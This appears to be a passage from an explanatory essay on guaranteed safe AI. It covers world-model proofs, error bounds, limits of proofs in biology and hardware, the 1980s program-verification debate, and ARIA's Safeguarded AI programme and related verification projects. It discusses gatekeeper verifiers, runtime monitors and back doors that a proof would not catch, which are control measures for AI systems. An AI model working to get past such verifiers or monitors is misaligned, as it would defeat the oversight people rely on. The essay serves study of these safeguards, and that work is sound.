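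Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to allow for errors in the world model as well. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets the specification within the model, then the AI meets it in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The formula is correct, but it assumes the bound ε, which has to be established separately. With half-hour steps, a year has 17,520 steps, so a 99% guarantee for a year needs an ε of about one in 1.7 million. To show this from records alone, with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 300 years of records with no model errors.

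An operator could also verify each day's schedule separately, using fresh forecasts. The paper recommends limited periods like this because they make the proof easier. It also recommends a runtime monitor and a backup controller, since nobody can simply switch off the grid. Daily proofs reduce the risk over a whole year only if each day's model is also more accurate.

### Biology, measurement and the machine in the crate

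Another of the paper's applications is DNA synthesis, where an AI would verify that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious bound for any sequence a customer orders. Critics objected in 2024 that biology has no complete set of symbolic rules for deducing what a new virus does to people. The rules for society are even less complete, so nobody could prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead whoever reads it.

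The usual reply is that physics does have such rules. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that our best theories are accurate for everything relevant to today's AI, since the open questions, such as quantum gravity, concern extreme conditions. A specification could also require that the system never enter those conditions. This is probably right about the laws, but it doesn't make them usable for something as complex as a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois produced what was then among the most complete simulations of a single cell, and it covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately minimal set of genes.

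Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, makes the better argument that engineers don't have to prove things about whatever exists, because they can design systems so that "adversaries in a specified class provably cannot break specified safety criteria". The paper's examples include a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a list of genomes, the proof is about a program that compares text, so it needs no biology and is comparable to the proofs about parsers. The proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, and deciding which sequences to include still requires the biology left out of the proof.

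Nobody knows the rules needed to prove what a new molecule does to a patient, but such gaps don't prevent proofs about a machine whose designers chose a property that doesn't depend on the missing rules. Omohundro's list of things to secure includes software, cryptography and hardware, as well as "social mechanisms", which must not be open to manipulation. Proving that social mechanisms meet this requirement seems out of reach because nobody has a formal description of what can persuade people. Even proofs about cryptography usually rely on the unproved assumption that some problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard.

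Critics also pointed out that rules are useless without data about the starting state. In 2024 a team from Google and Harvard published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. It took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a complete brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes, and it still wouldn't show what every cell is doing. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics couldn't predict whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, which they propose to infer cautiously from observations. That is sensible, but it produces estimates and is more or less how medicine already works.

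This objection is weak for many machines. The ground robot has to measure its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and its proof allows for errors in both. The grid operator can get measurements from meters. How much one has to measure depends on the property being proved, and designers have some control over how much is needed.

The objection that the deployed machine may not match the one described in the proof is harder to answer. Someone who buys a DNA synthesizer that comes with a proof can check the proof on a laptop in minutes, but can't use the laptop to confirm that the synthesizer's circuits are the ones the proof describes. The proof would still pass if the circuits had a manufacturing fault or a deliberate back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet doesn't even have the machine to inspect.

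Ammann says a party that didn't produce a proof needs good reason to trust that it concerns the system in question, and treats this as an open problem. For software, a partial solution is for the buyer to compare a digital fingerprint of the program with the one in the proof. For hardware, Dalrymple and colleagues propose building up from simple components such as sensors and memory chips, each with a proof based on physics and a way to reveal tampering. For instance, a chip could erase its secret keys if someone opened it. This makes cheating harder, but someone still has to inspect the factory's work to establish that it built the tamper sensor as designed, so the proof still depends on an assumption about the hardware. The proof is still useful, because aircraft need inspections too, and an inspector with a precise list of assumptions knows what to look for.

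The 2024 paper also responds to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of its arguments is that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI might find one plan that works without having a model good enough to rule out every harmful plan. Its knowledge might also be spread over billions of weights in a form no verifier can use.

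Their other answer is that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That is true, and it is an advantage because regulators and other outsiders can challenge an assumption they can read. But it is a better argument for writing assumptions down than for expecting them to be accurate enough for a proof.

### The same argument in the 1980s

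On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported the rising moon as a large Soviet missile attack. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith opened a 1985 paper about computers and nuclear war with this incident. He argued that a correctness proof compares a program with a specification, and that both describe the world through the same model. Mathematicians have a detailed theory of how programs relate to models, but there is no such theory of how models relate to the world. Every model leaves something out, yet the program acts on the world itself, including the part the model omits.

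In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer went further, distinguishing a program as a piece of mathematics from a program as something that makes a physical machine do things. One can prove that an abstract machine adds 2 and 2 correctly, but whether a particular chip will output 4 is an empirical question, like whether a bridge will hold, and deduction can't settle it with certainty. Fetzer concluded that the idea of program verification rested on confusing the two.

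Ten computer scientists replied with a furious letter calling the article irresponsible and dangerous. Critics often complained that Fetzer had refuted something no competent researcher believed, because everyone in the field knew that a proof about a program assumes a working machine.

In the 1980s a British defence laboratory designed a microprocessor called Viper and promoted it as mathematically proved. Avra Cohn, who did much of the proof work, warned in 1989 that a proof can cover only a formal description of a chip, not the chip itself or what its users intend. A company that had licensed Viper sued the Ministry of Defence over the claims in 1991, but it went into liquidation before a court could decide what "proved" meant.

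The argument about guaranteed safe AI is largely the same one. Critics say that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Supporters can point out that their definition makes the guarantee relative to a world model. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about the logic, and Fetzer's point about certainty stands. They disagree about whether the models will be good enough to make a conditional guarantee valuable, and the answer differs for a chip, a grid and a city. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a substantial gap at each step from the properties people want to the specification, the implementation and finally reality. It treats these gaps as a difficulty for all formal methods, not only those for AI.

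The newer proposal adds an attempt to include the gap between model and world in the calculation, using a set of distributions and an error probability for the model. Neither Smith nor Fetzer discussed anything quite like that. But the numbers still have to come from outside the proof, as with the 300 years of grid records.

### What ARIA stopped funding

The largest test of these ideas is ARIA's programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed it. The programme's first thesis, published in early 2024, had two aims. One was to show that frontier AI could do economically useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The other was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a verifier that every output must pass.

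The work had three technical areas. The first would build languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. The second would train AI to use them, and the third would apply the results to fields such as energy and transport. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second area, shortly before applications for its next phase closed.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each new frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so the skills that the second area was supposed to develop would probably be developed without ARIA's money. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. They decided to stop after ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't.

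In 2024, critics said that AI would do little to help with formal verification until it was too late to matter. They were wrong about finding proofs, as the compiled libraries that Anthropic verified show, but there has been no comparable success so far in modelling biology or society.

Ammann, now the programme's director, published the second version of the thesis in May 2026. It moves the £18 million meant for training AI, nearly a third of the total budget, into the tools. It gives two reasons for the change. AI is progressing quickly, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The thesis doesn't give the critics' objections as a reason, but they matter least in cybersecurity, the programme's new first target.

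Ammann describes progress along two axes, scope and scale. Scope is the kind of system that people can model and verify. It grows from discrete states to continuous ones, from certainties to probabilities and then to sets of probabilities, and from pure software to systems with physical parts and learned components. Scale is how close the verified result is to real use. It grows from toy examples to components, then to whole systems, and finally to software that people keep changing and attacking.

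Scale and scope don't advance together. seL4 is far along in scale, since attackers have tested it on a flying helicopter, but it models only a discrete machine. The proof about a car braking on generated pictures has more scope because it covers a neural network and a continuous world, but nobody has taken it beyond a simulator. The small grid above would have more scope than either, but it has no scale.

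One reason to start with cybersecurity is that scale is easiest to gain there. Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that verified components can withstand attacks, and says that the approach was held back by the cost of proofs, which AI can now reduce. AI is also making attackers more capable, which adds urgency. Dalrymple had given another reason in 2025: results come faster in information technology, which matters if AI may soon change society. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations and water works. These connections used to have their own wires but now often use the internet.

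Energy, transport and medical devices are still listed as later applications. For some of these, the output might be only a recommendation, with a checkable guarantee, that a person could accept or reject. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes an existing project on medicine supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before building its mathematical models, which suggests that much of the work is finding out what the world is like.

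For climate, epidemics and the economy, the thesis suggests checking consistency instead of correctness. For example, a proof might show that the parts of a climate model don't contradict each other, but not that the model matches the real climate. This claim is much smaller and more believable than the 2024 paper's example of an AI whose climate interventions come with a proof that they work.

The tools have to suit AI agents that produce far more proofs than people can read. One plan is a database that stores a theorem only after checking its proof, so that many agents can build on each other's work without trusting each other. People would still have to review the specifications and assumptions, so the programme also funds ways to find hidden assumptions and to show reviewers surprising cases, such as a blackout that the specification permits.

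Another part of the programme concerns who should decide what risk is acceptable. In the grid example, δ is a political choice, because a lower risk of blackouts costs more, and not everyone pays or suffers equally. Ammann also mentions specifications that limit the risk relative to doing nothing. For a grid, "doing nothing" would have to mean leaving the present operators in charge, so the point of comparison also needs a definition.

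### The computers that AI runs on

Some newer projects verify the infrastructure around AI, where the world model mostly describes computers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a project with researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL that ARIA funds through its 2026 cybersecurity call. The project is building software that runs language models for many customers at once, along with machine-checked proofs about that software. Two customers' questions often share a graphics processor, so a mistake could reveal one customer's data to another, and a carefully crafted request might stop the service for everyone. The call's principle is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", which is Kleppmann's argument about proof checkers.

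A proof that a system keeps two customers' data apart would be valuable, but it would not show whether the system's answers are harmful. Because the customers share a processor, their separation would also be exposed to the same timing side channels as seL4's partitions.

According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a June report by RAND, an American research organisation, aimed to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs.

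RAND is also paying for a practical test, which Galois' *High Voltage* describes. Galois and another company, Math, Inc., set out to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux kernel code with AI's help, in far less time than people would need without it. The code is part of WireGuard, which encrypts connections between computers. It carries out the handshake in which two machines agree on secret keys. The companies aim to produce a machine-checked proof that the code follows the protocol's specification and makes no memory errors. The project is close to Dalrymple's idea of securing links across the internet, but it deals with code that people already use.
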